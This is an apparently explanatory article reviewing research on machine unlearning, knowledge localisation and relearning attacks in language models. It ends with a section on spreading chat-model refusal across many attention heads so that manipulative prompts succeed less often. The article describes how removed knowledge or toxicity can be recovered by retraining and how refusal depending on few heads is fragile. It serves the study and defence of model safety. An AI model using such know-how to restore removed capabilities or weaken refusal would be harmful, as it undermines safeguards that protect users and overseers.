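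Retraining recovered up to 63% of the answers when the edit had targeted components found by causal tracing, but only about 20% when it had targeted the lookup stage. Guessing among the three possible sports would be right a third of the time, so the model edited at the lookup stage probably kept giving many of the false answers.

This is good evidence that output-based selection can be a bad choice, but weaker evidence that the lookup stage is uniquely good. In an appendix, training the whole model, all MLP blocks or randomly chosen components was competitive with the lookup edit. Much of the gap between 63% and 20% may therefore come from causal tracing doing worse than no localisation.

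The other relearning tests could not distinguish the methods. After the researchers edited a model to answer "golf" for every player of one sport, retraining it on half of those players restored the true sport for all the others, whichever components they had edited, because the model only had to learn one rule for the whole group. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7% of the answers, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the test was too weak.

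### Why the choice of components matters

Suppose an edit has changed the model's answers about 64 athletes' sports by altering a late component that converts the sport in the residual stream into an answer. The correct sport is still in the stream for all 64, so retraining on 32 of them can repair the shared component and also restore the answers for the other 32. If the edit has instead changed what the lookup blocks add for each athlete, the stream no longer contains the correct sports. Retraining on 32 athletes can then teach the model their sports, but it provides no information about the other 32.

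Changing the question format can expose the same difference without retraining, because the model may use other late components to answer in the new format. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained models to stop connecting basketball players with basketball. The table shows how often the models still gave the correct sport.

| Components trained | Original format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
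| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |

Attribution patching seemed to work perfectly until the format changed. Training the lookup blocks generalised best, but here too training the whole model came fairly close. All six models scored between 59.5% and 61.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so general damage does not explain the differences.

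Guo and colleagues also applied probes to the edited models. The early layers still represented the true sport almost perfectly after output-based edits, and represented it least after lookup edits. This is partly inevitable, since editing late layers cannot change the activations in earlier ones. Their explanation that output-based methods miss the lookup stage fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. In one test with CounterFact, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the late MLP blocks and 9% of those in the lookup blocks. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, so edits based on it could still change many lookup parameters.

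If toxicity works similarly, the heads that write toxic words, which Basile and colleagues searched for, may correspond to the late stage. Deleting them could leave earlier signals intact, and a few toxic examples might then be enough to train other heads to use those signals. But toxicity is more of a tendency than a collection of separate facts, so even if the deletion had targeted an early stage, retraining on some insults would probably bring back others, much as retraining on some basketball players restored the rest.

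### Does removal have to happen in the right place?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and Bansal, 2023) reports that a fact can be edited by changing weights other than those where localisation methods place it. Those methods might have been wrong about where the fact was. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves.

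They first trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on 90% of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They then trained the models on the remaining 10%, updating only a random tenth of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. To make the models unlearn that 10%, they trained either the same tenth of the vectors or a different random tenth. They repeated this with four unlearning methods and five random seeds.

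Knowing the right location did not significantly improve the balance between forgetting the last batch and retaining everything else for any method in either model (every p-value was above 0.3). Even when the researchers trained the MLP blocks to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen the last batch, the wrong tenth could reproduce them about as well as the right tenth.

These results show that a model can stop expressing knowledge without any change to the weights that store it, much as DPO bypassed the toxic neurons in GPT-2. A relearning test could show whether the unchanged weights make the knowledge easier to recover, but the main experiments did not include one.

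Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA*. They used gradient masks to insert the personal details of 1,200 fictitious people into known weights of models with one and seven billion parameters. Each person belonged to one of six groups, and text about a group could update only that group's 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then tried to remove the details of people in three of the groups.

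To check whether each method had changed the right weights, they calculated the probability that a weight from those groups would have a higher change score than a weight from elsewhere, with 0.5 being chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although it stopped the model from giving most of the addresses. Another method scored 0.915, but it was bound to score highly because it could update only the correct weights.

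Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and repeatedly asked for the details that had been removed. The models leaked the fewest email addresses after the method confined to the correct weights. But SimNPO was equally resistant for phone numbers and driving licence numbers, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after another imprecise method.

The experiment suggests that location affects how long a removal lasts, but it does not isolate location as the cause, because the confined method and SimNPO also used different loss functions. A cleaner comparison would apply the same loss to the correct weights in one model and to an equal number of random weights in another, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues did, and then retrain both models.

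Other recent work also links resistance to relearning with what an unlearning method changes. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that unlearning should change weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and avoid those that matter for the rest. A large overall change can be misleading because it may come from damage to useful weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets minor components of a model's representations, which are different from components such as heads or neurons. It compared versions with and without this targeting after they had forgotten almost the same amount, and the targeted version recovered less on both datasets. Starting from similar levels of forgetting makes the comparison fairer, since a model that has forgotten more at the start may also score lower after retraining.

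Some evidence also suggests that concepts are easier to remove if they are separated first. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, models with less entangled representations gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining. This supports localising a concept before deleting it, although less collateral damage does not show that the concept will stay removed after retraining.

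### Spreading a wanted behaviour over many heads

If a behaviour is easy to remove when it depends on a few components, developers should want the behaviours worth keeping to depend on many. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. They found that refusal in four models with seven or eight billion parameters depended heavily on a small share of the attention heads, and they trained the models to spread it across more of them.

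The method randomly switches off half of the heads in every layer while the model trains on examples of refusal. It doubles the outputs of the remaining heads so the average total stays the same. On ordinary requests, all heads stay on, and the model trains on its own earlier answers, a form of replay.

The two invented heads show why this spreads a behaviour. Suppose they now carry refusal, their total should be 2, and the loss is half the squared error. If A adds $a$ and B adds $b$, with $a+b=2$, the average loss over all the ways of switching heads on and off is

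$$\tfrac12\,(a^2+b^2).$$

With random switching, the loss is 2 if A adds 2 and B adds nothing, but only 1 if each adds 1. Without the switching, both arrangements would have a loss of zero. The switching therefore favours spreading the contribution across A and B. It would also favour spreading out a concept that a developer had deliberately concentrated, so later training that switches off heads at random could undo the localisation.

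After the training, refusal weakened much more gradually as heads stopped working. In three models, the rate of harmful answers to manipulative prompts fell from 38–100% to 2% or less. The fourth model improved but remained vulnerable to some of these prompts. Most general ability scores changed by less than two percentage points, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

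Huang and colleagues measured how refusal was spread across heads before and after training, which is good evidence that its location changed. It is less clear that the spread made the models more resistant to manipulative prompts. The main results compare the trained models with the originals, which had not received the extra refusal examples, so those examples may explain some of the improvement. Training a model on the same examples with all heads on would separate the two effects. The main experiments also do not include further fine-tuning, so they do not show whether refusal spread over many heads would survive it better than refusal held in a few.
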